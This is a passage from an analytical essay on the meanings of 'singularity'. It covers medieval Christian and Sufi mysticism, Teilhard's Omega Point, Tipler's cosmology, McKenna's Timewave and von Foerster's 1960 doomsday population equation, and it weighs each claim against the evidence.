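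A hermit who spends his days resenting his neighbours lives a singular life in one of the senses METS gives, but he lacks Rolle's singular love. Rolle knew people could confuse the two. He warned Kirkby that her visitors loved her because they saw her fasting and enclosed, and said he would not love her so readily for anything she did outwardly, because he cared whether her will agreed with God's.

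Rolle's singular love is closer to union than the *Cloud* author's singular life. Rolle writes that love "makes us one with God", but his comparisons leave it unclear how complete the oneness is. He compares the soul to coal that takes on the fire so fully "that it is fire", and to wool that takes the dye so well that it is like the dye. In the first comparison the soul becomes what it loves, while in the second it remains a soul and comes to resemble what it loves.

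### Ibn Arabi and the number three

Ibn Arabi came from Murcia in Muslim Spain and died in Damascus in 1240. Each of the 27 chapters of his *Fusus al-Hikam* ("Ringstones of the Wisdoms") concerns the wisdom of one prophet. The last is about Muhammad, whose wisdom is *fardiyya*. R. W. J. Austin translates this word as "singularity" in his 1980 translation. Ali translates it as "uniqueness" in *Inscriptions of Wisdom*, a translation of Ibn Arabi's own summary of the book with a later commentary.

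The wisdom of another prophet, Hud, is *ahadiyya*. Ali translates this as "unity", but Twinch, in *The Circle of Inclusion*, translates it as "uniqueness". This can confuse a reader who uses both, because "uniqueness" then stands for two Arabic words, each linked to a different prophet.

In the last chapter, Ibn Arabi says that the whole affair began and ended with Muhammad, who was a prophet while Adam was still "between water and clay" and later came as the last of the prophets. Ibn Arabi then adds, in a translation on the quotation site Quotewise, that "three is the first of the singulars", and that every singular beyond one derives from it.

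Ibn Arabi's writing on *fardiyya*, or "singularity", is partly about threeness, which the English word doesn't convey. *Fardiyya* comes from the Arabic word *fard*, which also means an odd number. Many ancient and medieval writers thought of one as the source of the numbers and not as a number itself, which makes three the first odd number. Ibn Arabi connects this with a saying in which Muhammad names three things that God made him love: women, perfume and prayer.

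According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ibn ‘Arabî* (2008), Ibn ‘Arabî held that God never repeats himself, so every created thing is unique at every moment. On this view, uniqueness in this more general sense wouldn't mark a turning point in history either, because it wouldn't distinguish one moment from the rest.

| Author | Word | What it applies to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
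| The *Cloud* author | Singular | A way of life | Solitary, in body or spirit |
| The *Cloud* author | Oned | The soul and God | Joined, with wills in agreement |
| Rolle | Singular | Love | Without equal, and fixed on Jesus alone |
| Ibn Arabi | *Fardiyya* | Muhammad | A unique rank, connected with the number three |

For Ibn Arabi, the likeness to the futurists' word comes entirely from the translator, and Ali's readers would not notice it. The two English authors chose "singular" themselves, but as an adjective with a meaning close to that of the Latin *singularis*, "alone" or "one of a kind". The mathematicians' term comes from the same Latin word, and it suits points where a function behaves differently than it does nearby. The shared origin explains why the words look alike, but it is not evidence that a hermit who called his life singular expected a break in history.

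### Union and James's four marks

The psychologist William James gave the best-known description of mystical experience in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). He listed four marks:

- **Ineffability:** the person cannot adequately put the experience into words.
- **Noetic quality:** it seems to the person to give knowledge, and not just a feeling.
- **Transiency:** it rarely lasts longer than half an hour, or an hour or two at most.
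- **Passivity:** the person may prepare for it, but then feels in the grip of a higher power.

James thought that ineffability and insight were enough to make a state mystical, and that such states were usually also transient and passive. A singular life, meaning a solitary one, has none of these four marks. A hermit can describe his cell, learns nothing about God just by living in it, may stay for decades, and chose to live there. Rolle's singular love fits better. He writes that he "cannot tell it", that God gives it to whom he will, and that anyone who had it would know that he loved God. But it isn't transient, because the soul goes on singing until death.

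The union in *The Cloud of Unknowing* has a much shorter timescale. *The Cloud* says that a single impulse of the will toward God takes no longer than an "athomus", the smallest medieval unit of time, which METS gives as 15/94 of a second, or 22,560 to the hour. Methley accepted that a sudden change happens in this prayer but thought that nobody could find the exact word for it. *The Cloud* also describes passivity, telling the friend it addresses to be like the wood and let grace be the carpenter. Effort comes first, though, and METS interprets the image of the "foot" of love as a sign that the contemplative has an active part.

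The noetic mark is harder to apply, because the *Cloud* says that love can reach God but thought cannot. The contemplative may come away certain that God was present but with nothing new to tell others about God. If someone claims to have learned something but can't say what it is, other people have very little to check.

METS finds few references to union in the *Cloud* and cites the historian Bernard McGinn's view that union is one of many possible metaphors for meeting God. The metaphor also covers very different claims. The *Cloud* author insists that God and the soul remain different in essence. His "accordance of will" is roughly like the union of two people who agree completely about where to live but are still two people.

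On Twinch's reading, Ibn Arabi thought that only God truly exists, so nobody was ever separate from God, and people are blessed when they become aware of a closeness that was always there. His followers and critics have often called this view the "oneness of being", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he never used the phrase. The *Cloud* instead describes union as two wills coming to agree, so it is far from obvious that a Carthusian and a Sufi who both reported "union" would be reporting the same thing.

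### A change without a date

Rolle and the *Cloud* describe a change that happens to one soul at a time, through prayer and grace. It could happen in any century, and to one sister in a convent but not another. Neither gives a date for it, and neither is describing the collective end of history that other religious thinkers predict.

Ibn Arabi's *fardiyya* doesn't follow this pattern, because it is the rank of one historical person and his readers cannot acquire it by praying. His idea of "realization" comes closer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realization means finding the truth within oneself instead of accepting it on someone's authority, though he thought people could do this fully only by following the prophets.

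Rolle makes one promise that resembles a forecast. He tells Kirkby that if she spends all day in prayer and meditation, she will grow greatly in the love of Jesus and "feel much of delight, and within short time". He specifies a condition, an event and a rough period, which starts when she takes up the practice. Kirkby could judge for herself whether the promise came true.

But the promise has no clear threshold. If she felt a little delight after three years, it would be hard to say whether that was "much" or whether three years was "short". Rolle could also explain why she felt no delight at all. She might still take pleasure in some earthly thing, which he says keeps people far from the highest love. Or God might not have given her the grace, at least if she was waiting for the delight of the third degree. These explanations may be sincere, and they follow from what he believed about grace,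 but they mean that no amount of unrewarded prayer would prove him wrong.

### What could count as evidence

A person who reports union with God makes at least three claims: that she had an experience, that it seemed to be oneness with God, and that it was oneness with God. The dispute is about the third claim. Her word is good evidence for the first two, as it would be for a headache, because although people sometimes lie or misremember, nobody else is better placed to know.

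In *The Existence of God* (1979), the philosopher Richard Swinburne argues that things are probably as they seem to be, unless we have some special reason for doubt. If I seem to see a dog in the garden, I don't need to prove that my eyes work before believing that there is one. By the same principle, someone who seems to be aware of God would be entitled to believe that she is, and others would have some reason to believe her.

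A critic can reply that we have many ways to catch mistakes about dogs, such as having a friend look out of the window or checking for footprints, but nobody can look into a contemplative's soul to see whether God is there. For example, Ibn Arabi reported a vision at Cordoba in 1190 in which he met all the prophets from Adam to Muhammad, and only Hud spoke to him. Twinch notes that Ibn Arabi once said the prophets had gathered to visit a sick man. A later follower said they had come to congratulate Ibn Arabi on becoming the Seal of the Saints. No other witness could say which explanation was right, or whether the prophets had come at all.

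What contemplatives report may also have ordinary explanations. Rolle recommends fasting and staying awake at night, though in moderation, and both can affect the mind. The *Cloud* warns that beginners who strain too hard can produce an unnatural heat in their chests and mistake it for the fire of love, and that the devil can produce a false heat too. Rolle, however, treats burning as a mark of the highest love.

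A natural cause for the experience does not by itself refute the claim of union with God, since seeing a real dog also has causes in the brain. But as with Vinge's symptoms of a coming singularity, the experience is evidence only if it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. If a month of fasting and prayer would give 30 percent of people a feeling of oneness whether or not God existed, the feeling would not be evidence. A believer would have to argue that fewer people would have it if God did not exist, and nobody knows how to measure that.

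James concluded that people who have mystical experiences usually treat them as authoritative, and have a right to, but that nobody else has a duty to accept the revelations uncritically. He seems correct about the duty, but the right he grants is too broad if it lets mystics ignore objections, because they can be as mistaken as anyone else about what caused their experiences.

The other standard argument is that mystics from different religions who never met describe the same thing, so it is less likely that each of them made it up. The philosopher W. T. Stace argued in *Mysticism and Philosophy* (1960) that their experiences share a core awareness of unity, which they later interpret according to their own beliefs. Scholars have compared Ibn Arabi with the Christian mystic Meister Eckhart, the Hindu philosopher Shankara and the Zen teacher Dogen.

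Similar reports from different contemplatives are stronger evidence when the reports are independent, and many Christian ones were not. METS traces passages in the *Cloud* to Augustine, Richard of St Victor and the writer known as Pseudo-Dionysius, whom other medieval mystics also read. Monks who learned from the same book what to expect provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. Comparisons between distant traditions are more informative, but they also give translators and scholars the most freedom to decide what counts as the same.

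In a 1978 essay, the historian of religion Steven Katz made the more basic objection that mystics' training shapes the experience itself, not just their later interpretation of it. Twinch reports a similar, earlier view from Ibn Arabi, that God appears to each person in the form in which that person believes. Katz concluded that the experiences differ from one tradition to another, whereas Ibn Arabi concluded that God takes all these forms and that no one should hold to one belief while denying the rest. The variety of mystics' reports fits both conclusions, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

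Even complete agreement would not settle the question. Nearly everyone who stares at a red square and then looks at a white wall sees a greenish patch. Their reports agree because human eyes work the same way, even though there is no patch on the wall. Human brains might likewise produce a feeling of oneness under similar conditions in every country.

Rolle suggests looking at the person's life instead. He lists seven signs that someone has the love of God, including an end to greed, a change from talking about earthly things to talking about God, and joy in suffering. He says the other signs are not enough without a willingness to bear pain and injury. Other people can observe several of the signs, at least roughly. For example, they would have reason to doubt a man who claimed to love God above everything but kept cheating his tenants.

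But Rolle did not think the signs could prove the love was there. He wrote that "nothing that I do" outwardly proves that he loves God, since a wicked man might fast and keep vigil as much as he did, and hypocrites do good to win praise. Yet if someone says he loves God but will not do what he can to show it, Rolle's advice is to "tell him that he lies".

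## The Omega Point and the end of history: Teilhard, Tipler and McKenna

Rolle and the *Cloud* author wrote about what God might do in one soul, but three twentieth-century writers expected a spiritual culmination for everyone, at the end of a process as old as matter. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit palaeontologist on Sandberg's list, called this culmination the Omega Point. The physicist Frank Tipler adopted the name for the last moment of a collapsing universe. Terence McKenna, an American writer on psychedelic drugs, expected the culmination on 21 December 2012.

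### Complexity, consciousness and Omega

Teilhard set out his theory in *The Phenomenon of Man*, which he wrote around 1940. His religious superiors would not let him publish it, and it appeared in 1955, after his death. He begins with what he called the law of complexity-consciousness. Everything has an outside, which scientists study, and an inside, which is at least a trace of consciousness. As the outside becomes more complex, the inside becomes more conscious. An atom has almost no inner life, a worm has a little, and a dog has much more. From there the argument runs:

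1. Matter has organised itself into atoms, molecules, cells and animals, and consciousness has grown along the way.
2. In humans, consciousness became reflective. An animal knows, but a person knows that she knows. Teilhard compares the change to water that warms gradually and then boils.
3. People share what they think, so thought now forms a layer around the Earth, as living things do. He called this layer the noosphere, from the Greek word for mind.
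4. The Earth is a finite sphere, so a growing population cannot spread out forever. People press closer together, depend on each other more, and begin to think together.
5. This convergence ends in a single centre, the Omega Point.

Teilhard did not expect individuals to disappear into the centre. *Omega Point*, a page on the website organism.earth, summarizes a 1950 essay in which he distinguished two kinds of unity. In one, separate selves dissolve into a common foundation. In the other, which he thought evolution favours, they become more themselves as they draw together. He expected the whole human race to unite in something like the way good friends become closer without becoming one person.

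Teilhard also argued that Omega must already exist, because a centre that appeared only at the end could not attract anyone now. In the book's epilogue he identified it with Christ. For him, Omega is therefore present at every moment as God, although humanity has yet to reach it.

Teilhard gave no date for the Omega Point's arrival, but he expected an immense stretch of time between the present Earth and the final one. He used the word "singularity" in a different sense from the futurists. In the title of his 1954 essay *The Singularities of the Human Species*, it refers to the features that set humanity apart from other species. One of these is a possible critical point at the end of human development, an event much like Omega. Even there, the word means a peculiarity of our species, and he did not take it from physics. The organism.earth page lists "Singularity" as another name for the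 Omega Point, but the website chose that name, so the listing is not evidence of how Teilhard used the word.

### Medawar's review

Teilhard asked people to read the book "purely and simply as a scientific treatise". The biologist Peter Medawar, who had recently shared a Nobel Prize, reviewed it on those terms in the philosophical journal *Mind* in 1961 and called most of it nonsense. He thought Teilhard could be excused of dishonesty only because he had taken great pains to deceive himself before deceiving others.

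Medawar complained mainly that Teilhard used words such as "energy", "tension" and "force" as if they kept their scientific meaning after he had removed it. Teilhard says, for example, that a "radial energy" draws things toward greater complexity. A physicist can calculate a moving ball's energy from its mass and speed, but radial energy has no unit and no instrument can detect it, so a biologist could not find out whether an orchid has more of it than an oyster. If the only sign of radial energy is that things have become more complex, it cannot also explain why they did.

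The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky admired Teilhard and defended him in *The Biology of Ultimate Concern* (1967). He argued that Teilhard's book combines science with metaphysics, theology and poetry, and that readers should judge it as a combination. A picture of the world can be consistent with the scientific evidence without following from it. This is a reasonable defence of Teilhard's vision, but it gives up Teilhard's own description of the book and the claim that evolution gives scientific grounds to expect Omega.

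Even the growth of complexity is weaker support than it looks. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould pointed out in *Full House* (1996) that life began near the lowest possible level of complexity, so there was far more room above than below. If each lineage is equally likely to become simpler or more complex at every step, but none can fall below a minimum, maximum complexity will still tend to rise over time, while the most common level stays near the bottom, where the bacteria are. A record like ours could therefore arise without anything pulling life toward greater complexity.

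Teilhard also argued from what people need to believe. According to organism.earth's summary of a 1951 essay, he wrote that people who saw no escape from total death would lose their zest for life, and that evolution would then stop. But many people expect total death and still raise children and plant trees. Even if he were right about human motivation, that would show only that the belief in an escape is useful, not that it is true.

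### Tipler's final singularity

Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, tried to turn Omega into physics. According to Krüger, he and the cosmologist John Barrow had already equated it with the singularity at the end of a closed universe. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Tipler identified that final singularity with God. The theory requires at least these conditions:

- The universe stops expanding and collapses.
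- The collapse leaves no event horizons, so that every region can keep exchanging signals with every other until the end.
- Life survives, spreads through the universe and steers the collapse so that it goes faster in some directions than in others. The resulting differences in temperature supply energy.
- Minds move from flesh to computers, since no body could survive the heat.
- These computers process an infinite amount of information before the end.

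The last condition can be met in a finite time because infinitely many operations can fit if they speed up fast enough, as the doublings do in hyperbolic growth. Time measured by counting thoughts would then have no end.

Tipler thought that minds with this much capacity would raise the dead by simulating them, and that they would not need records of who had lived. He calculated that there are at most about 10 to the power 10⁴⁵ possible human beings. Because that number is finite, an unlimited computer could simulate them all, including everyone who ever existed.

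Tipler's physical and religious senses of "singularity" match even by the strictest standard, because he uses "the final singularity" and "God" to name the same thing. In a 2013 interview that Krüger quotes, he called the singularity "transcendent to the natural world".

But a universe could collapse into a final singularity without any survivors, and then there would be nothing for Tipler to call God. Unlimited computing power also does not imply goodwill. Tipler argued that simulating the dead would take only a tiny share of the final minds' resources, so a little kindness would be enough, but this does not show that the minds would want to do it.

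Tipler also predicts a technological singularity, which he considers a small event on the way to the cosmic one. Most futurists reason forward from present machines, but in the passages Krüger quotes, Tipler reasons backward from the final state of the universe. That state requires minds that can survive without biological bodies, so he concludes that people must build human-level artificial intelligence and copy themselves into computers. In 2013 he expected this within the century and thought the necessary hardware already existed. If the universe never collapses, his argument for human-level machines fails, although people might still build them.

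### The universe speeds up

A simplified equation shows what the first condition demands. In suitable units, a closed universe of size a obeys

(da/dt)² = C/a − 1 + Λa²/3

where C depends on the amount of matter and Λ (lambda) is the cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that pushes the universe apart. If Λ is zero and C is 1, the right-hand side reaches zero at a = 1, so the expansion stops there and reverses. If Λ is 0.6, the right-hand side falls to about 0.1 at a = 1.36 and then rises again. The expansion slows down, never stops, and later speeds up. A closed universe can therefore expand forever.

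In 1998 two teams of astronomers reported that distant exploding stars were dimmer, and so farther away, than they would be if the universe's expansion were slowing, which meant that the expansion was speeding up. The simplest explanation is a positive Λ, large enough to prevent a collapse. Such a universe violates two of Tipler's conditions. It does not collapse, and it has event horizons because distant regions eventually lose contact.

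Tipler kept the theory. In *The Physics of Christianity* (2007), he argued that our descendants will annihilate ordinary matter for fuel, that this will cancel the energy behind the acceleration, and that the universe will then collapse after all. Nobody has observed the process he needs. He expects our descendants to carry it out on a cosmic scale largely because he thinks the universe has to end in the Omega Point, which is the claim in dispute.

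Astronomers haven't entirely ruled out a collapse. In 2024 and 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps millions of galaxies, reported hints that dark energy, the cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, is weakening. If other measurements confirm this, a distant collapse would be less far-fetched than it seemed in 2000. But dark energy could weaken without the expansion ever reversing, and a collapse would meet only the first condition on the list.

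A separate prediction has clearly failed. In 1994 Tipler calculated that the Higgs boson, then undiscovered, should have a mass of about 220 GeV (a unit of particle mass). In 2012 physicists at CERN found the particle and measured its mass at about 125 GeV. Tipler deserves credit for publishing a number that an experiment could disprove.

### McKenna and the singularity at the end

McKenna's theory of novelty rests on the observations that the universe has become more complex and that it has done so at an increasing rate. By the late 1990s he was claiming that twenty years now produce as much novelty as a billion years did five billion years ago, according to St John (2023), in *Terence McKenna’s Psychedelic Compressionism*, an excerpt from a biography. McKenna concluded that history is heading for a moment of infinite novelty, which he often called the eschaton, from the Greek for "last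 thing". He thought that this moment pulls the past toward it.

In *Dreaming Awake at the End of Time*, a talk given in San Francisco on 13 December 1998, McKenna (1998) defined a singularity as "a place where you agree that the rules are canceled". His examples were the big bang, which he called science's "one free miracle", and the centres of black holes. He then argued that physicists had put their singularity at the wrong end of time. If something enormous can spring out of nowhere, he said, we should look for it in "domains of immense complexity", where there are already minds, machines and cultures, rather than in an empty beginning. He admitted that "it's maybe not a sure thing that you will get a singularity" there.

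In this talk, McKenna took the word from physics. His argument doesn't depend on a machine more intelligent than people, which was the essence of Vinge's singularity. He may still have known Vinge's use, which had been in print for fifteen years, and he was certainly interested in technology. *An Insufficiently Advanced Technology For McKenna's Magical 2012* (Sirius, 2012) contrasts McKenna's partly technological vision with the more purely mystical one of José Argüelles, another writer on 2012.

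McKenna (1983) predicted in an earlier talk, *The Syntax of Psychedelic Time*, that people would integrate a "global electronic selfhood". He gave the talk in July 1983, six months after Vinge's column. The phrase "post-biological singularity" comes from the hosting website's introduction to the transcript, so it isn't evidence that McKenna was using the word "singularity" by then.

It may be more reasonable to expect something new from a complicated world than from nothing, as McKenna argued, but that doesn't make it reasonable to expect something infinite. Physicists also have evidence for the big bang, including the faint radiation it left across the whole sky. McKenna's singularity lay in the future, so it could leave no such traces unless time works backward, as he believed.

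### A curve from the I Ching

McKenna drew the course of novelty as a curve, the Timewave. The idea came to him in the Amazon in 1971, when he was taking psychedelic drugs. He derived the curve from the I Ching, an ancient Chinese book of divination built on 64 hexagrams. Each hexagram is a stack of six lines, and each line is either solid or broken. The traditional order of the hexagrams is the King Wen sequence. In outline:

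1. Count how many lines change from each hexagram to the next. The first hexagram is all solid and the second all broken, so the first count is 6. The next few are 2, 4, 4, 4 and 3.
2. Draw the 64 counts as a graph, turn a copy upside down by rotating it 180 degrees, and fit the two together.
3. Measure how far apart the two graphs are, and how much their slopes differ, on three scales. Add the results to get 384 numbers, one for each line of the 64 hexagrams.
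4. Repeat the pattern on larger and smaller scales to make a continuous curve.

If f(x) is the height of the finished curve x days before the end, then f(64x) = 64·f(x). The same shape therefore repeats on a scale 64 times longer, and the height falls to zero at the end. McKenna interpreted a falling curve as rising novelty and a rising curve as a return to habit. He thought periods in which the curve has the same shape resemble each other, even if one lasts a month and the other five years.

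McKenna said he did this work "under the instruction of the voices in my head". That doesn't make the theory false, since a person can get a correct idea from a dream, but it gives other people no reason to accept it. He also offered evidence of hidden order in the sequence. He said that counts from one to six should be about equally common in a random sequence, but he found no fives and many twos and fours.

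Most of this pattern has an ordinary explanation. The hexagrams come in 32 pairs, and the second of a pair is usually the first turned upside down. Turning a hexagram over changes lines only in matching positions, such as the top and bottom, so the count is always even. The few hexagrams that look the same upside down are paired with their opposites, so all six lines change. Half of the 64 counts therefore could not have been five. If the other 32 were random, about three would be fives on average, and there would be none about 4 percent of the time. The absence of fives is mildly curious, and whoever arranged the hexagrams may have intended it, but it is not evidence that the sequence describes history.

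### How the end date moved

The curve contains no calendar date, so somebody has to decide which day corresponds to zero. St John reports that McKenna first counted from the day his mother died, and that an early expected end date passed. By 1975 he and his brother Dennis had chosen a different starting point. Their book *The Invisible Landscape*, as quoted in *Terence McKenna's Timewave Zero Theory*, a page on a website devoted to the curve, dates a cycle of about 67 years from the end of the war and the first use of atomic weapons in 1945 to "around the year 2012".

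Peter Meyer, who worked on the mathematics and software for McKenna, reconstructs the calculation in *The Zero Date Reconsidered* (2014). The I Ching has 384 lines, so McKenna took 384 days as a basic period. Multiplying that by 64 gives 24,576 days, or about 67 years. Counting that many days from the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 gives 18 November 2012.

In the 1983 talk McKenna gave the date once as 12 November 2012 and once as 15 November. He also described another method, in which he slid the curve along the calendar until it fitted his intuition about Athens under Pericles, then checked it against his intuition about the French Revolution.

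McKenna later learned that a cycle of the Maya calendar ended in December 2012. Meyer says McKenna moved his date to 22 December to match it, then settled on 21 December around 1991. The 33-day change shifted Hiroshima, the event he had used to fix the original date, into a flat part of the curve where nothing very novel should happen.

By 1998 McKenna was treating the Maya date as support for his own. He told his San Francisco audience that "something is trying to deliver a message" through several calendars at once. But a match between the two dates is evidence only if neither was adjusted to fit the other. The Maya prophecy is also partly modern. Whitesides and Hoopes (2012), in *Seventies Dreams and 21st Century Realities*, trace it to the archaeologist Michael Coe, who suggested in 1966 that the Maya expected Armageddon when the cycle ended. Coe mistakenly dated this to 24 December 2011,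 and several popular books and a television programme repeated his date.

McKenna sometimes gave an exact time for the end and sometimes allowed so wide a range that he had not really given a date. He put the zero point at six in the morning, Colombian time. Yet in 1983 he had called the date only the centre of "a cloud of probability", and in the 1998 talk he said that people could argue about whether the eschaton would arrive in 2000, 2012 or 3000, and that twelve years hardly mattered on the scale of a thousand.

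### Watkins's objection

In January 1996 Matthew Watkins, a British mathematician, met McKenna at the Maya ruins of Palenque in Mexico and took him through the construction. In *Autopsy for a Mathematical Hallucination*, Watkins had reduced the 384 numbers to a single formula. He found that the method described in *The Invisible Landscape* does not produce the numbers printed at the back of the book. The software gets them only by reversing the sign of half of the 64 values that record differences in slope. The manual called this step the "mysterious 'half twist'" and said the reason for it was "not well understood at present".

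Without the half twist, the numbers and the curve would be different. McKenna could not remember why he had included it. He suggested that it preserved a geometric property of the double graph, but never defined the property. Watkins replied that the half twist does the opposite. Suppose the graphs have the same shape at positions 20 and 40, and the differences in slope on the three scales contribute 2, 3 and 6 to the number at each position. The formula adds them at position 20, which gives 11, but reverses the sign of the first at position 40, which gives 7. The curve would have different heights where the graphs have the same shape, so its height can't be a measure of the shape.

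Watkins reports that McKenna conceded the theory had "no basis in rational thought". McKenna wrote an introduction to Watkins's article, calling it the strongest and most interesting critique yet, and, according to Watkins, named it the "Watkins Objection". But he didn't give up the Timewave. In *Watkins Answered*, he re-examined whether the construction measured what he had intended, and he later endorsed a revised set of numbers by the physicist John Sheliak.

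In *The Watkins Objection is Not Fatal*, Meyer proposed leaving out the half twist. He considered the new curve quite similar to the old one and suggested checking whether it fitted history at least as well. This fairly answers the charge that one step was arbitrary, but Watkins says that McKenna had looked at the curve without the half twist and agreed that it did not seem to map novelty. If so, the correct calculation produces a curve that does not match history. But if the new curve fits as well as the old one, then a curve produced by a mistake had also seemed to fit, so a good fit is very weak evidence for the theory.

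### What each man exposed to refutation

| | Teilhard | Tipler | McKenna |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Minds converge on God and remain distinct | Minds in a collapsing universe process infinite information | Novelty becomes infinite |
| To whom | Humanity | Everyone who has ever lived | Humanity, and perhaps the universe |
| When | No date | Many billions of years from now | 21 December 2012 |
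| By what cause | Growing complexity, and the attraction of Omega | Gravity, with life steering | The pull of the end on the past |
| What would show it false | Human extinction before the convergence | Expansion that never stops | The arrival of 22 December 2012 |

When asked how he differed from Teilhard, McKenna answered that "he's me without drugs or immediacy", according to St John. McKenna thought people would have found him more credible if he had put the end in the remote future. He was probably right, but a remote date only makes a claim safer to make, without making it more likely to be true.

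Tipler's predicted end is much further off than McKenna's, but astronomers could test it within four years of his book because it depends on how the universe is expanding now. Teilhard's theory doesn't depend on anything that can be measured now. He held that humanity could not die out before reaching its goal, so extinction before then would prove him wrong, but nobody would be left to observe it. He thought people might reach Omega in near-perfect harmony, or evil might grow alongside good until humanity split over whether to accept Omega. Because he allowed for both outcomes, a century of peace or a century of war would fit his theory.

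McKenna's date failed. The curve has no values after zero, so his theory could not account for any day from 22 December 2012 onward. But Meyer insists that the theory never implied that date, and in January 2014 he looked for a new one. One of the curve's major falls begins 16,384 days before the end. He first matched it to the oil crisis of October 1973, which gave an end date of 26 August 2018. But he saw other candidates, such as the end of the dollar's link to gold in 1971, which would give a date in 2016. Next he tried a rule by which two events that closely resemble each other determine the end date. The assassinations of Julius Caesar and John F. Kennedy gave 28 September 1995. That date had already passed, so he decided that the two events did not match after all. Finally, he took the attacks of 11 September 2001 as the start of one of the three deepest falls in the curve's last twenty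 years. This gave possible dates in 2005, 2010 and 2018. He chose the only one still in the future, 8 July 2018, but that forecast also failed.

Anyone fitting the curve to history can choose the events as well as the end date. Scientific American's *Was Psychedelic Guru Terence McKenna Goofing About 2012 Prophecy?* lists wars, revolutions, famines, plagues and scientific advances among the events McKenna counted as novel, and almost every year has something of the kind. Suppose the curve is falling half of the time, and someone tests it on ten famous events. By luck alone, at least eight of the ten will land on a falling stretch about 5 percent of the time. A tester who tries a hundred different end dates should expect about five of them to do this well, and can improve the score further by choosing other events. Meyer himself grants that "novelty" is hard to define in a way that would let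 anyone assign values to historical events.

McKenna and his followers could have removed most of this freedom by fixing the end date, asking twenty historians who had never seen the curve to rate the novelty of each decade since 1500, and comparing the average ratings with the curve. The historians would have disagreed about some decades, but McKenna would no longer have chosen both the curve's position and the events it had to fit.

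## Population and economic growth: singularities defined by an equation

McKenna chose the end date of his curve, whereas three researchers at the University of Illinois calculated one in 1960 by fitting an equation to estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The equation predicts an infinite population in November 2026. This is a finite-time singularity, so the word keeps its mathematical meaning, and anyone could test the equation before that date by comparing it with population figures.

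### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with ordinary exponential growth, dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of people and a is the birth rate minus the death rate. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food. That assumption produces an S-curve. The three authors proposed the opposite for humans, who can communicate and form coalitions until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. More people then means better protection against hazards and a higher growth rate. They wrote this as a = a0·N^(1/k), which gives

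dN/dt = a0·N^(1 + 1/k)

and the solution N = K/(t0 − t)^k, where t0 is the date at which N becomes infinite. Fitting it to 24 population estimates by least squares gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a typical error of about 7 percent. Since k is so close to 1, the growth equation is almost exactly dN/dt = a0·N², the hyperbolic case from the start of this report.

The fitted date, 2026.87, had an error range of 5.5 years either way, or roughly 2021 to 2032. Choosing a particular Friday the thirteenth was partly a joke. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, von Foerster supposedly picked his own birthday, though 2026.87 does fall in that week.

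The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Formula's growth rate | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% | 1.0% |

The formula did well for about thirty years. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), found it more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts. He says the real population began to lag behind it around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the date. The two accounts barely conflict, because the curves of actual and predicted population cross at about that time,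 and a 1 percent error in the population count moves the crossing by most of a year.

The failure is visible much earlier in the growth rates. The formula required the rate to rise every year, but the actual rate peaked in the early 1960s, soon after the paper came out, and by the mid-1970s it was below the formula's. Someone who checked only the total would have missed this for almost twenty years, because the actual population was still larger than the formula predicted.

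### Why growth slowed

The equation combines births and deaths into one number, a, and assumes that cooperation always raises it. Cooperation did raise it for a long time, mainly by keeping children alive. But Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that families had fewer children as mortality fell, especially once contraception and city life spread. The same progress later slowed growth by reducing births.

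Population growth could not have followed the formula for much longer even if families had stayed large. The highest national birth rates on record are roughly 50 a year per thousand people, so a population with that birth rate and no deaths would grow by about 5 percent a year. The formula's growth rate passes 5 percent in 2007. Anyone could have worked this out in 1960, and critics at the time objected that the model ignored practical limits on how fast human numbers can rise, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026).

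To offer some reassurance about its extrapolation, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" calculates that Charlemagne could have predicted the date, t0, to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, compared with about ten for the paper's own prediction. This shows only that the estimate of t0 gets more precise as t0 approaches, provided that the equation is right. It doesn't test whether population growth will keep following the equation. The paper also runs the formula backwards, apparently for fun, which puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of the age of the universe. It accepts that the equation fails in the distant past, when people could not communicate as the model assumes.

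### What the authors meant, and what people wrote in 2026

The line under the paper's title makes the prediction conditional on people continuing to multiply as they had over the previous two thousand years. Population stopped growing that way, so the prediction, read strictly, has not been refuted. But the authors attached no such condition when they concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations, and that our great-great-grandchildren would therefore not starve but "be squeezed to death".

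The formula does imply extreme crowding just before t0. One day before, it gives a population of about 62 trillion. If those people were spread evenly over all the land on Earth, each would have a little over two square metres. An hour before t0, there would be about ten people on every square metre.

They wanted readers to prevent this and proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady. They estimated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The global birth rate has since fallen slightly below half that level without a worldwide control, but the population is still rising because people live longer and many are young. Origo reports that the United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084.

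Time magazine reported that von Foerster predicted doom "not as a mystic does" but with "earnest and scholarly equations". Ámbito's *Una ecuación matemática anticipó el fin del mundo para noviembre de 2026* (2026) says that some mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the work ridiculous and plainly absurd, and that von Foerster and his coauthors defended their calculations. The equation later appeared in ecology textbooks, before a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 and in an abortion case at the US Supreme Court in 1971.

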